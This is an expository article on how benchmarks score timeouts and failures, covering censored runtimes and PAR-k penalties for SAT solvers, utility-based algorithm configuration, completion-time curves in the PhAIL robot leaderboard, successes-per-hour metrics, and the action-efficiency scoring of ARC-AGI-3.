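Janota and Jakubův (2026), in *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*, had language models write both an SMT solver, primo, and a faster version of ParamILS to tune it. The tuner minimised mean runtime on 473 formulas, with a limit of 10 seconds. Janota and Jakubův then ran the leading configurations on the full benchmark of 1,753 formulas and kept the best. With that configuration, primo's PAR-2 score at SMT-COMP's limit of 1,200 seconds was 28% better than with its default settings and 13% better than that of OpenSMT, one of the two best solvers for such formulas at SMT-COMP 2026. Tuning for mean runtime under a short limit thus improved PAR-2 under a much longer one, although the extra selection on the full benchmark may have helped.

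### Learning from runs that stopped

A selector usually predicts each solver's runtime from features of the new instance, such as its number of variables. Many of the runs in its training data timed out. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) used 26 data sets from a standard collection, in which 7% to 73.5% of runs had timed out, depending on the data set.

Dropping runs that hit the time limit, or recording the limit as their runtime, makes a model's predictions too low, just as it makes an average too low. In their later work on online selection, Tornede and colleagues explain how recording the limit has this effect in ordinary regression. Suppose a run stopped at 5,000 seconds would have taken 9,000. A prediction of 8,000 is off by 1,000 seconds, but training compares it with 5,000, treats the error as 3,000 seconds too high, and adjusts the model to predict a shorter runtime.

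SATzilla, a selector that won several medals in the 2007 SAT Competition, used a method that the statisticians Schmee and Hahn had published in 1979. It fills in the missing times with the model's own estimates:

1. Fit the model as if every stopped run had finished at the limit.
2. For each stopped run, draw a bell curve around the time the model predicts, discard the part below the limit, and take the mean of the rest.
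3. Enter that mean as the run's time and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For example, a simple model might predict the same time for every instance, with a standard deviation fixed at 15 seconds. Three runs finish in 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and a fourth reaches the 50-second limit without finishing. Leaving out the unfinished run gives a prediction of 30 seconds, and counting it as 50 gives 35. In a normal distribution centred on 35, the values above 50 have a mean of 57.9. Replacing the 50 with 57.9 raises the prediction to 37.0. Repeating the step gives 58.3 and 37.1, and further rounds change little.

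Tornede and colleagues report that SATzilla's developers found both shortcuts too optimistic and this loop the most accurate. They also doubt the loop's assumptions, because the bell curve makes very long runs extremely rare, whereas solvers' runtimes often have a long tail. In addition, Schmee and Hahn designed the loop for simple linear models. A later version of SATzilla avoided the problem by predicting the points a solver would earn under the 2007 purse rule, which gave a timeout zero points and so left no values missing.

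Run2Survive keeps the runtimes and uses models from survival analysis, which can use stopped runs as they are. For each solver it grows a *random survival forest*, a large set of decision trees that each sort a new instance into a group of training instances with similar features. At each completion time in the group, the method divides the number of runs that finished then by the number still going, and it adds up these fractions. Averaging the sums over the trees gives a curve, much like a Kaplan-Meier curve, that shows the chance that the solver will still be running on the new instance at each moment.

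The selector still has to choose between curves, and the choice depends on the penalty. Suppose the limit is 60 minutes. One solver always takes 40 minutes, and another finishes in 5 minutes four times out of five but otherwise times out. If timeouts are counted at the limit, the second solver averages 16 minutes and wins. Under PAR-10 it averages 124 minutes and loses. The two tie when the penalty factor k is 3.

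Tornede and colleagues built versions of Run2Survive that minimised expected runtime, expected PAR-10, or a loss that rises increasingly steeply with time, whose shape they tuned on the training data. Measured by PAR-10, the runtime version beat every existing selector on 8 of the 26 data sets, the PAR-10 version on 13 and the steep-loss version on 12. The steep-loss version also beat the best single solver on all but one data set, which no existing selector did. Even on PAR-10, the PAR-10 version did better than the runtime version on only 10 data sets and worse on 9.

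The cruder method, which enters the time limit as the runtime of a stopped run, also did better than its bias would suggest. It gave the best results for three of the four existing selectors that could use stopped runs in different ways, and the Schmee-Hahn loop did not improve the regression model's typical result. A selector only needs to rank the solvers correctly, so a bias that lowers all the predictions may do little harm.

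### A penalty from the user's needs

These methods handle the missing times, but they don't determine how bad a timeout is. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) argue in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* that whoever needs the problem solved should decide that.

Their example has 100 problems and two algorithms. Algorithm A solves 99 of the problems in 1 second each, then spends ten days on the last without solving it. Algorithm B spends ten days on every problem and solves none. Nearly everyone would choose A, but we can't tell from this which has the lower average runtime. B might have finished each problem moments after the tenth day, while A might have needed 100 years for its last one, for an average of about a year. If neither would ever have finished its unsolved problems, both averages are infinite. People can therefore rank the algorithms without knowing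 the average, so a rule based on the true average must be missing something.

PAR-k ranks A first at any k, so the example is not evidence against it. Graham and colleagues argue against such penalties on different grounds, starting from six conditions on a person's preferences. The first four adapt the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set in 1944 for rational choice between gambles, and the last two are specific to runtimes.

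| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C |
| Monotonicity | Someone who prefers A to B prefers a gamble with a higher chance of A |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | Replacing each possible outcome with a gamble that is equally good leaves the whole equally good |
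| Eagerness | A certain answer at some moment is at least as good as a run that cannot finish any sooner |
| Relevance | Certain success within the limit is better than certain failure |

Critics of expected utility have disputed its independence condition most often, because people's choices between gambles sometimes violate it. Graham and colleagues reply that runtimes differ from most gambles because the user can limit the loss by stopping the run.

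They prove that anyone whose preferences meet all six conditions ranks algorithms by the average of some *utility*, a number for how good each outcome is. This utility is 1 for an immediate answer, never rises as the run gets longer, stays above 0 until the time limit, and is 0 for a timeout. Asking a user to compare an outcome with a gamble reveals its utility. For example, if a user with an hour to spare considers a guaranteed answer after 20 minutes as good as a 70% chance of an instant answer and a 30% chance of none, the 20-minute answer has a utility of 0.7. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists for each user who meets the conditions, but puts very few other constraints on its shape.

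Money gives it a definite shape. Suppose a user pays α dollars per second of computing, earns v dollars for a solution and stops at a limit of C seconds. A run that succeeds after t seconds brings in v − α × t, and a timeout brings in −α × C. Ranking solvers by average profit is the same as ranking them by an average in which a solved instance counts as t and a failure as C + v / α. That is PAR-k with

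k = 1 + v / (α × C).

The penalty is the value of a solution measured in computing time. If a solution is worth $50 and an hour of computing costs $2, a solution is worth 25 hours. The right k is then 26 with a one-hour limit and 3.5 with a ten-hour limit.

Setting k to 1, which counts each timeout at the limit, implies v = 0. Graham and colleagues call this ridiculous, since nobody would spend computing time on a problem whose solution was worth nothing. By the same formula, PAR-2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds implies that a solution is worth 5,000 seconds of computing, and PAR-10 implies 45,000. If organisers change the limit but keep k, the implied value changes too. When the SAT Competition cut the limit of its parallel track from 5,000 seconds to 1,000, the value implied by PAR-2 also fell by a factor of five, although solutions had become no less important to users.

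Graham and colleagues also object that PAR-k can fall when the time limit rises. A run that needs 6,000 seconds scores 10,000 under PAR-2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds, but only 6,000 with a limit of 7,500, so the same solver gets a better score despite running for longer.

This makes sense if a solution is worth 5,000 seconds, because the user has spent another 1,000 seconds and gained 5,000, a net gain of exactly 4,000. The problem is the runs that remain unsolved. PAR-2 raises their score from 10,000 to 15,000, but the user has wasted only another 2,500 seconds, so the score should be 12,500. Suppose seven of ten runs need 6,000 seconds and three never finish. Raising the limit lowers the average from 10,000 to 8,700. If three need 6,000 seconds and seven never finish, it raises the average to 12,300. PAR-2 scores under different limits are therefore not comparable, even for one solver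 on one set of instances.

### Deadlines nobody knows

Many users do not pay by the second and only need the answer by a deadline. If they know the deadline, the best solver for them is the one that solves the most instances before it. Often they don't know it. In an example from Graham and colleagues, a chip manufacturer checking a new design can always wait a little longer, but at some point a manager will demand a result or a competitor will get ahead. When the deadline is uncertain like this, the utility of an answer after t minutes is the probability that the deadline has not yet passed.

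To turn a vague deadline into a curve, Graham and colleagues recommend choosing the distribution of deadlines with the *maximum entropy*, meaning the one that adds the fewest assumptions to what the user knows. The table gives the resulting curves for several states of knowledge about a deadline of around 60 minutes, with the shape parameter of the last two set to 1.

| What the user knows about the deadline | Curve | Utility after 15 min | After 45 min | After 120 min |
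|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 minutes | Step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 60 minutes | Uniform | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60 minutes on average | Exponential | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| At least 60 minutes, with a known order of magnitude | Pareto | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| As likely before 60 minutes as after, with a known order of magnitude | Log-Laplace | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

PAR-k also fits this scheme. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, show that it ranks solvers the same way as a utility of 1 − t / (k × C) for a run that finishes in time t, within the limit C, and 0 for a run that doesn't. This utility can be read as the probability that a user's deadline has not passed when the run finishes. On this reading, the deadline has a 1-in-k chance of falling before the limit, with every moment equally likely, and otherwise falls at the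 limit. PAR-2 therefore suits a user with a 50% chance of being interrupted before the limit, and PAR-10 suits one with a 10% chance.

At k = 1 the deadline is certain to come early, but nobody can predict when. This is the uniform curve in the table, and it makes the plain capped average a sensible rule for a user who faces such a deadline and values only the solution. The objection that this average makes a solution worthless therefore holds only for users who pay for time and know their limit.

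### What the wrong curve costs

In 2023, Graham and colleagues tested whether the choice of curve matters in practice. They used existing data on 972 randomly chosen settings of the solver minisat, each run on 20,118 instances that took at least a second with the default settings. For each of four curves, they found the setting with the highest average utility, then scored each winner under all four curves. A score of 1 is the best any of the 972 settings achieved.

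| The user's true curve | Tuned for uniform | Tuned for exponential | Tuned for Pareto | Tuned for log-Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.976 | 0.705 |
| Exponential | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.995 |
| Pareto | 0.998 | 0.835 | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| Log-Laplace | 0.649 | 0.994 | 0.630 | 1.000 |

In three of the twelve mismatched cases, the user lost more than a third of the attainable value. The largest loss was 37%, for a user with a log-Laplace curve and a solver tuned for Pareto. In four other cases, the loss was under 3%. With the parameters used here, the uniform and Pareto curves led to nearly interchangeable settings, and so did the exponential and log-Laplace curves. A user with the wrong formula but roughly the right timescale might therefore lose very little.

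For their other test, Graham and colleagues rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition, which they chose because its small field made the results easy to read. Each curve gave a different top three, but these could differ only in the order of the same three solvers, so the result is weaker evidence than the minisat table, which shows how much a user loses. They report that the choice of curve affected the other tracks similarly.

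### Tuning for a stated utility

A utility that runs from 1 to 0 also makes tuning easier to do reliably. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, point out that no number of quick runs can prove that a solver has a low average runtime, because the next run might take a century and ruin it. Such a run can lower the average utility only slightly. If U is the solver's true average utility, U(C) the average with stopped runs treated as finishing at the limit C, and u(C) the utility of an answer at C, then

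U(C) − u(C) × (share of runs unfinished at C) ≤ U ≤ U(C).

For a user whose deadline averages 60 minutes, an answer after five hours has a utility of 0.007 on the exponential curve. Even if a tenth of the runs are unfinished by then, not knowing their true runtimes leaves the average utility uncertain by less than 0.001. According to the 2023 theory, this user needs 666 runs, each capped at three hours, to estimate any solver's average utility to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, even if the solver's average runtime is infinite.

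The configurator that Graham and colleagues built on this idea starts with many short runs and raises the time limit only when necessary, but it could compare only a small, fixed list of settings. Graham and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces*, removed that restriction with COUP, which keeps drawing new settings and focuses on those that might still turn out best. They use a daily scheduling problem to show why runtime is the wrong target. A schedule that takes 200 days to compute is not 100 times worse than one that takes two, since both arrive too late.

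COUP came with proofs, but its practical performance was a secondary concern until Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown improved it in their 2025 paper. They compared it with SMAC, a widely used configurator without such guarantees, on four SAT solvers and 20 sets of instances. Both configurators tuned for a utility that fell with the logarithm of the runtime and reached 0 at one hour. After four days of tuning, the results were within 10% of each other in 71 of the 80 cases. SMAC was ahead by more than that in five cases and COUP in four. A user who can specify the utility can therefore have the guarantees with little loss in quality, though the researchers concede that specifying it is not always easy.

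### One rule for many users

Contest organisers can reasonably reply that they serve thousands of users with different deadlines, have to award one set of medals, and need a rule simple enough for entrants to check. Nobody could agree on a single utility curve for all SAT users, and a curve chosen by the organisers would be as arbitrary as k = 2 and harder to explain. The 2009 organisers had already concluded that the best solver depends on what the user needs. Graham and colleagues mention contests whose organisers gave up on finding a formula and let a jury of researchers decide, but a jury's decision is not much easier to check.

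How much harm the simple rule does depends on how close the contest is, and anyone with the runtimes can measure it. Graham and colleagues did this for the 2023 SAT Competition in the 2025 paper. With the limit of 5,000 seconds, the official winner came first at every value of k, unlike in 2019, when the winner changed between PAR-3 and PAR-4. The time limit mattered more than k. With k = 2 and a limit below about 1,000 seconds, the solver ranked fourth would have won.

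Some comparisons don't require a utility function. If one solver has completed at least as many instances as another at every moment, and more at some moment, every user should prefer it, whatever their deadline. The 2023 winner beat the solvers ranked 8th and 16th in this way. It also led the solver ranked 21st at all times beyond about 10 seconds, so only a user with a very short deadline could prefer the 21st.

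Researchers can go further and publish every solver that might be best for someone. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) proposes this for algorithms whose answers improve the longer they run. Its method drops an algorithm only once there is high confidence that it is worse than another across all time budgets. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) studies SAT solvers specialised to particular families of formulas. Its main comparison uses a penalty modelled on PAR-2, whose value it calls arbitrary, and it also plots total time against the number of formulas solved.

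A contest has to pick a winner, so it still needs a single rule, even if different solvers might each be best for someone. The organisers' reply is much weaker for a company that tunes a solver for its own work. The company has one user, usually knows what an hour of computing costs, and can estimate what a late answer would cost. If it is unsure only about the deadline, it can look for the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. In the 2023 data, that was the fourth-ranked solver for someone who did not know whether the limit would be above or below 1,000 seconds. This solver was never far behind the best, whereas the winner could be far behind under a short limit.

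## PhAIL: completion-time curves for robot policies

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, is a benchmark for robot arms that scores running out of time differently from a failure that can't be undone. A solver that runs out of time leaves its formula intact and might still have produced an answer with a longer limit, whereas a robot that drops an item on the floor has usually lost it for good. The company Positronic Robotics introduced PhAIL at the end of March 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The full method, whose author works at the company, and the results below followed in May.

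The robot must move wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries one at a time from one bin to another. Four *policies*, programs that turn camera images into arm movements, control the same kind of arm: OpenPI's π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.6 from Nvidia, SmolVLA from Hugging Face, and ACT (Action Chunking Transformer). Positronic trained all four on the same 449 demonstrations, mostly with default settings. The author warns that tuning each policy separately could change the ranking.

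The May results cover about 995 runs, or *episodes*. In 396 of them, a person steered the arm by remote control, which provides the human reference. Each policy has between 118 and 165 episodes. Software picks the next policy at random, and the operator does not know which one is running. During an episode, the operator can only press a safety stop. Each episode has a total time limit of 30 seconds multiplied by the number of items. According to *Introducing PhAIL*, Positronic's launch post, a typical episode has eight items and a limit of 240 seconds, and the best policy moves about half of the items in that time.

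### Dropped items and unfinished items

PhAIL measures the time per item, from one successful placement to the next, and handles the possible endings as follows:

- An item that reaches the other bin counts as completed, with the time it took.
- An item still in progress when the episode's time runs out is right-censored.
- An item that falls outside the workspace gets an infinite time.
- A safety stop adds one item with an infinite time.

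A Kaplan-Meier curve then gives the share of items placed by each moment. Items with infinite times are never placed, so the curve levels off below 1. The policies dropped 3.5% (GR00T) to 5.7% (ACT) of items outside the workspace. Timeouts were far more common and ended 64% to 89% of episodes, depending on the policy. PhAIL reports inconsistent rates of safety stops. SmolVLA's rate is 18.6% of episodes in the main results and 12.2% in the breakdown of failures, but it is the highest of the four policies in both.

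An example shows why dropped items need an infinite time. Suppose a hasty policy handles ten items, placing five in 20 seconds each and dropping the other five after 5 seconds each. A careful policy places all ten in 30 seconds each. If the analyst treats the drops as censored, the hasty policy has five items under observation at 20 seconds, and all five finish. Its curve rises to 1 and its restricted mean is 20 seconds, so it looks faster than the careful policy. This result relies on the assumption that the dropped items would have reached the bin at the same pace as the others. If the analyst instead gives the drops infinite times, the hasty policy's curve stops at 0.5, and its restricted mean up to 240 seconds is (5 × 20 + 5 × 240) / 10 = 130 seconds.

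Medical statisticians call an event that rules out the one of interest a *competing event*. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) cites an analysis of stem-cell transplant patients, some of whom died without relapsing. The estimated five-year risk of relapse was 51.5% when those deaths were treated as censored and 31.6% when they were treated as competing events. The difference was smaller in a Danish register of 84,843 hip replacements, described in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011). The estimated share of implants that had failed by five years was 4.3% with deaths censored and 4.1% with deaths as competing events. By ten years, when more patients had died, the estimates were 8.5% and 7.2%.

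Ranstam and colleagues also defend the censored version for one purpose. A patient deciding on surgery may want to know how long the implant would last if they lived long enough for it to fail. Similarly, an engineer may want to know how fast a robot arm would be if its gripper were fixed. The censored version is the wrong one for a warehouse that has to use the gripper as it is.

Giving dropped items an infinite time can slightly underestimate the share placed when a policy has many drops and many timeouts. Suppose one item falls after 10 seconds, another is censored when its time runs out at 20, and two more reach the bin at 30 and 40. The Kaplan-Meier method shares the censored item's weight among all items with longer times, including the dropped item with its infinite time, so the estimated share placed is two thirds. But the censored item had already lasted past 10 seconds, when the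 first one fell. The *cumulative incidence function*, the standard method for competing events, shares the censored item's weight only between the two items still in progress, and gives three quarters. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulated benchmark for factory robots, takes the medical approach, treating failures as competing outcomes and jobs still open at the end as right-censored.

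### Four measures and three winners

PhAIL's main score is *human-relative throughput*. For each of the four kinds of object, PhAIL divides the human restricted mean completion time by the policy's, both up to 240 seconds, and averages the four ratios. A score of 100% means the policy is as fast as a person steering the same arm. The table compares this score with three other summaries of the same runs.

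| Measure | OpenPI | GR00T | ACT | SmolVLA | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-relative throughput | **13.8%** | 13.3% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Restricted mean over all items (s) | 77.7 | **77.2** | 100.9 | 165.8 | 10.5 |
| Placed within 30 seconds | 47% | **51%** | 44% | – | – |
| Chance of beating a human on an item | 10.0% | 9.5% | **13.4%** | 2.7% | – |

OpenPI and GR00T swap places between the first two rows because an average of ratios gives more credit for being very fast on one object. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds on each of two objects. A policy that takes 50 seconds on one and 110 on the other has a mean of 80 seconds and an average ratio of 14.5%. A policy that takes 78 seconds on both has a better mean but a lower average ratio, 12.8%. In PhAIL the two policies score almost the same, with 95% confidence intervals for human-relative throughput of 12.2% to 15.7% for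 OpenPI and 12.0% to 15.2% for GR00T.

The camera's position makes a bigger difference than the choice between these policies. GR00T completed 57.8% of items when the external camera was on the same side as the bin the robot was picking from, and 35.6% when the camera was on the opposite side and the other bin blocked part of the view.

ACT ranks first in the last row for a different reason. That measure is how often a randomly drawn item handled by the policy was completed faster than one handled by a person. People take about 10 seconds per item, so the result depends almost entirely on the first few seconds of the policy's curve, where ACT's is the highest. By 30 seconds, ACT's curve has fallen below those of OpenPI and GR00T, and ACT does worse than both in the restricted mean, which counts the whole 240 seconds.

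When two curves cross like this, which policy ranks higher depends on the summary statistic. Suppose a person always takes 10 seconds to place an item. Policy A places a fifth of its items in 8 seconds and the rest in 120, while policy B places every item in 60. A ranks higher on how often it beats the person (20% of the time, versus never for B), but B ranks higher on mean time (60 seconds, versus 97.6 for A).

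The author recommends human-relative throughput as the main score because it covers both speed and reliability and resembles the units per hour that warehouse managers already use. That is a good reason to prefer it to a race against a person, since a manager gains little from an arm that is occasionally quick but usually very slow. But the human reference needs care, because the score depends on how the person does the task. *Introducing PhAIL* reports 64 items an hour for OpenPI, which is 19% of the rate for a person steering the arm (330) and 5% of the rate for a person using bare hands (1,331).

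### Testing the whole curve

PhAIL uses a separate test to check whether two policies with close scores differ at all. The test is based on the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic*, the largest vertical gap between two curves. PhAIL calculates this gap for each of the four kinds of object and averages the results. To estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, the test repeatedly draws two groups of episodes from the pooled runs of both policies and compares them. It draws whole episodes because items from one episode tend to have similar times.

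Averaging the gaps object by object keeps differences that partly cancel in a single pooled curve. For example, one policy may be ahead early on with towels and another later on with batteries. On PhAIL's close pairs of policies, the average per-object gap is between 12 and 18 percentage points, two to four times the gap between pooled curves.

Medical researchers more often use the *log-rank test*, which adds up differences in the rate of events over the whole period, so an early lead can cancel a later deficit. *Weighted Lin-Wang Tests for Crossing Hazards* describes sixty mice with leukaemia, half of them treated. The difference in survival was not significant under the log-rank test (p = 0.24), but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and two similar ones gave p-values of about 0.001. Survival curves often cross, as they did in 47% of the 175 medical studies in a review cited by *Statistical Inference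 Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves*.

To find out how many episodes each test needs, the author simulated smaller benchmarks by drawing between 5 and 30 episodes per policy and object, 300 times for each size. The target was to detect a difference in at least 80% of the draws. All tests separated SmolVLA from the others with ten episodes or fewer. For the three close pairs, the results with up to 30 episodes were:

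| Pair | Largest gap between curves | Success within 30 s, success within 60 s or restricted mean |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T and ACT | Reached 80% at 25 episodes | None reached 80% |
| OpenPI and ACT | Reached 80% at 30 episodes | None reached 80% |
| OpenPI and GR00T | 63% at 30 episodes | None reached 80% |

The author predicts that about 45 episodes per object would separate the last pair. These numbers are probably optimistic. The simulation draws with replacement from the roughly 35 episodes that exist for each policy and object. It therefore treats the observed gaps as the true ones and adds new noise, which tends to enlarge the largest gap between two curves. The test detects a difference between OpenPI and GR00T in 63% of the draws but not in the full data (p = 0.12). The evidence that ACT differs from the other two is stronger, because the log-rank test on the full data also detects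 that difference.

The largest gap between two curves cannot also serve as the score, because the resulting rankings can be circular. In a constructed example with three curves, A is ahead of B at their largest gap, B is ahead of C at theirs, and C is ahead of A at theirs. PhAIL therefore uses the test to decide whether two policies differ and the restricted mean to decide which is better.

### The operator, the clock and the 240 seconds

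Treating a safety stop as censoring would break the Kaplan-Meier method's assumption that censoring is noninformative, since the operator stops the arm when it is already misbehaving, for example by pushing a bin off the table. PhAIL avoids this problem by counting the stop as a failure. A nervous operator could still lower a policy's score, but one who doesn't know which policy is running cannot easily favour any of them. The rule may also be too lenient, because a stop adds only one infinite time even if six items were still in the bin.

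Even though a clock triggers timeouts, the censoring of later items depends on earlier ones, because the clock runs for the whole episode. If the first seven items take 230 seconds, the eighth has only 10 seconds left. *Dependence modeling for recurrent event times subject to right-censoring with D-vine copulas* (2017) calls this "induced dependent right-censoring". *Nonparametric Marginal Analysis of Recurrent Events Data under Competing Risks* (2017) explains that it arises even when the overall limit is independent of everything else, if successive times are correlated. In PhAIL they are strongly correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71 within an episode.

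The effect can be large. Suppose a policy needs 20 seconds per item in half of its episodes and 100 seconds per item in the other half, where the camera has a worse view. In a 240-second episode, the policy finishes all eight items under the good condition. Under the bad one, it finishes two and runs out of time 40 seconds into the third. The Kaplan-Meier curve for the eleven items from one episode of each kind drops from 1 to 3/11 at 20 seconds and to 0 at 100, so the restricted mean is 20 + 80 × 3/11 = 41.8 seconds. But a user who sends the robot one item under a randomly chosen condition waits 60 seconds on average. The pooled estimate understates the average wait when a policy's performance varies, because good episodes supply most of the items.

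Resampling whole episodes widens the confidence intervals to account for the correlation but does not remove this bias. A simple check would be to draw the curve from the first item of each episode, which always has the full time limit available, though this would use only about a quarter of the data.

The limit of 240 seconds also sets the penalty for a dropped item. Suppose one policy places 95% of its items in 20 seconds each and drops the rest, while another places every item in 30 seconds. With a limit of L seconds, the first policy's restricted mean is 19 + 0.05 × L, which is 25 seconds for a limit of 120 and 31 for a limit of 240. The second policy has the lower mean only if the limit is above 220 seconds. PhAIL varied the limit between 30 and 240 seconds and concluded that a different, equally defensible value could reorder the leaderboard.

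With longer time limits, the penalty for failures can outweigh everything else in the average. *OSCAR* (2026), on robots that must decide whether to wait for an obstacle to move or find another route, counts each failed trip as 3,600 seconds and attributes one method's poor average to that figure. As in PAR-k, the right penalty for a lost item depends on the user. For example, four minutes may be too much for a wooden spoon but far too little for a battery that rolls under a machine.

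### Successes per hour

Many robotics papers of 2025 and 2026 combine speed and reliability in a simpler number, the successes per hour. *π*0.6* (2025), which trains a robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes, calls it throughput. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, gives the usual formula:

successes per hour = 3,600 × (number of successes) / (total seconds observed).

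This is the reciprocal of the time per success. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data with real robots, plots it beside a completion time that excludes failures.

A failure therefore adds only its own duration to the total time. The hasty policy above takes 5 × 20 + 5 × 5 = 125 seconds to place five items, or 144 an hour, while the careful policy places 120 an hour. The hasty policy ranks first by throughput but far behind by PhAIL's restricted mean, at 130 seconds against 30. Throughput suits a site with an endless supply of cheap items and plenty of floor space. If clearing up each dropped item holds up the robot for more than 5 seconds, the careful policy has the higher throughput. *SuperSuit* (2026), which tests robots that move around while handling objects, includes such recovery and reset time in the total, along with timeouts and safety stops.

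Like time per success, throughput rewards giving up early. *RL-100* (2025) reports a robot that achieved 20 successes in the time a human expert steering it took to achieve 17, and attributes this partly to ending unpromising attempts early. That is an advantage if the robot can freely start another attempt, but on a production line the failed item may block the next one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out that, if jobs are independent, a robot with a 95% success rate completes twenty in a row only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for a robot with a 99% rate.

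Speed and reliability are hard to separate when most failures are timeouts. In *π*0.6*, most box-assembly failures came from exceeding the 600-second limit. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) found that playing a policy's movements 1.9 times faster raised its success rate from 46.2% to 53.3%, and notes that speed alone can help because slow episodes count as failures. A policy can also become more reliable but slower. In *HELP* (2026), two rounds of further training raised a robot's throughput on one laboratory task from 13 to 18 and then to 42 successes an hour. Across the paper's tasks, the first round mainly improved the success rate and made execution slower, so timing only the completed runs would have shown a decline in speed.

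Some papers explicitly penalize failure. *SAIL* (2025), on making robots move faster than the people who taught them, introduced *throughput-with-regret*, which rewards quick successes and subtracts a fixed amount for every failure. In wiping a board, SAIL's successful runs averaged 10.44 seconds and those of a sped-up standard policy averaged 14.54, but SAIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the standard policy in nine. The standard policy scored higher on throughput-with-regret, 3.48 to 3.18. Under plain throughput, SAIL would have wiped more boards per hour if failures averaged less than about 13 seconds. With ten attempts each, the difference between seven and nine successes could easily be chance.

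*Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, counts each failure as twice the policy's average time for a success. If s is the success rate and t is that average, the penalised time is (2 − s) × t. Faster policies therefore get a smaller penalty for each failure. A policy that succeeds half the time, in 10 seconds on average, scores 15 and beats one that always succeeds in 16. Because 2 − s is never more than 2, a policy that is more than twice as fast as another scores better however rarely it succeeds, as long as it succeeds at least once.

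## ARC-AGI-3: no credit for unfinished levels

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple video games that test how efficiently an AI agent learns something unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which released the benchmark in March 2026, scores an agent by comparing its number of actions with the number people needed. This is a zero-credit efficiency score, because a level the agent does not finish scores zero. PhAIL and PAR-k instead penalize each failure in seconds. The foundation adapted its scoring method from robot navigation.

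### Success weighted by path length

By 2018, researchers who trained robots to find their way through buildings were using many incompatible tests. A working group, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a single main measure, *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

SPL = (1 / N) × sum of Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Here N is the number of test episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeds in episode i and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that travels 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that episode. To succeed, the robot must also signal that it has arrived, so it fails if it passes the goal without recognising it.

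The group wanted one number for both reliability and directness, but a reader cannot tell from it which of the two is lacking. In Anderson and colleagues' examples, SPL is 0.5 both for a robot that takes the shortest path in half of its episodes and fails in the rest, and for one that always arrives but takes a path twice as long as necessary. They suggest reporting other measures alongside SPL, such as the distribution of path ratios and the remaining distance to the goal.

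*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020), from a later working group, kept SPL but listed its known faults. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted radius scores zero, like one that never moves. This cutoff also makes the average noisy. If a robot always follows the shortest path but stops just inside the radius half the time and just outside it otherwise, its nearly identical episodes score either 1 or 0. Over 100 episodes, its SPL would have a standard error of 0.05.

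### Squared ratios and weighted levels

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels, which the player must finish in order. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking. An agent that loses can try the level again, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the restart counts as an action. Losing therefore delays the agent, and a level usually stays unfinished because the agent reached a limit.

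ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls the score *relative human action efficiency*. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent finishes it in a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

An unfinished level scores 0. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If the agent finishes the first k of n levels, then

game score = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1 × S₁ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + … + n)].

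The total score is the average over all games. The formula in the benchmark's technical paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an agent that plays the games from images, reports that the official scorer applies the cap after squaring. An agent therefore reaches the cap once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

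The first part of the formula caps the score. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an agent that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

| Levels 1 to 4 | Level 5 | Weighted average | Ceiling | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline actions | Unfinished | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% fewer actions | Unfinished | 76.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Baseline actions | Five times the baseline | 68.0% | 100% | 68.0% |
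| 10% fewer actions | Five times the baseline | 78.0% | 100% | 78.0% |

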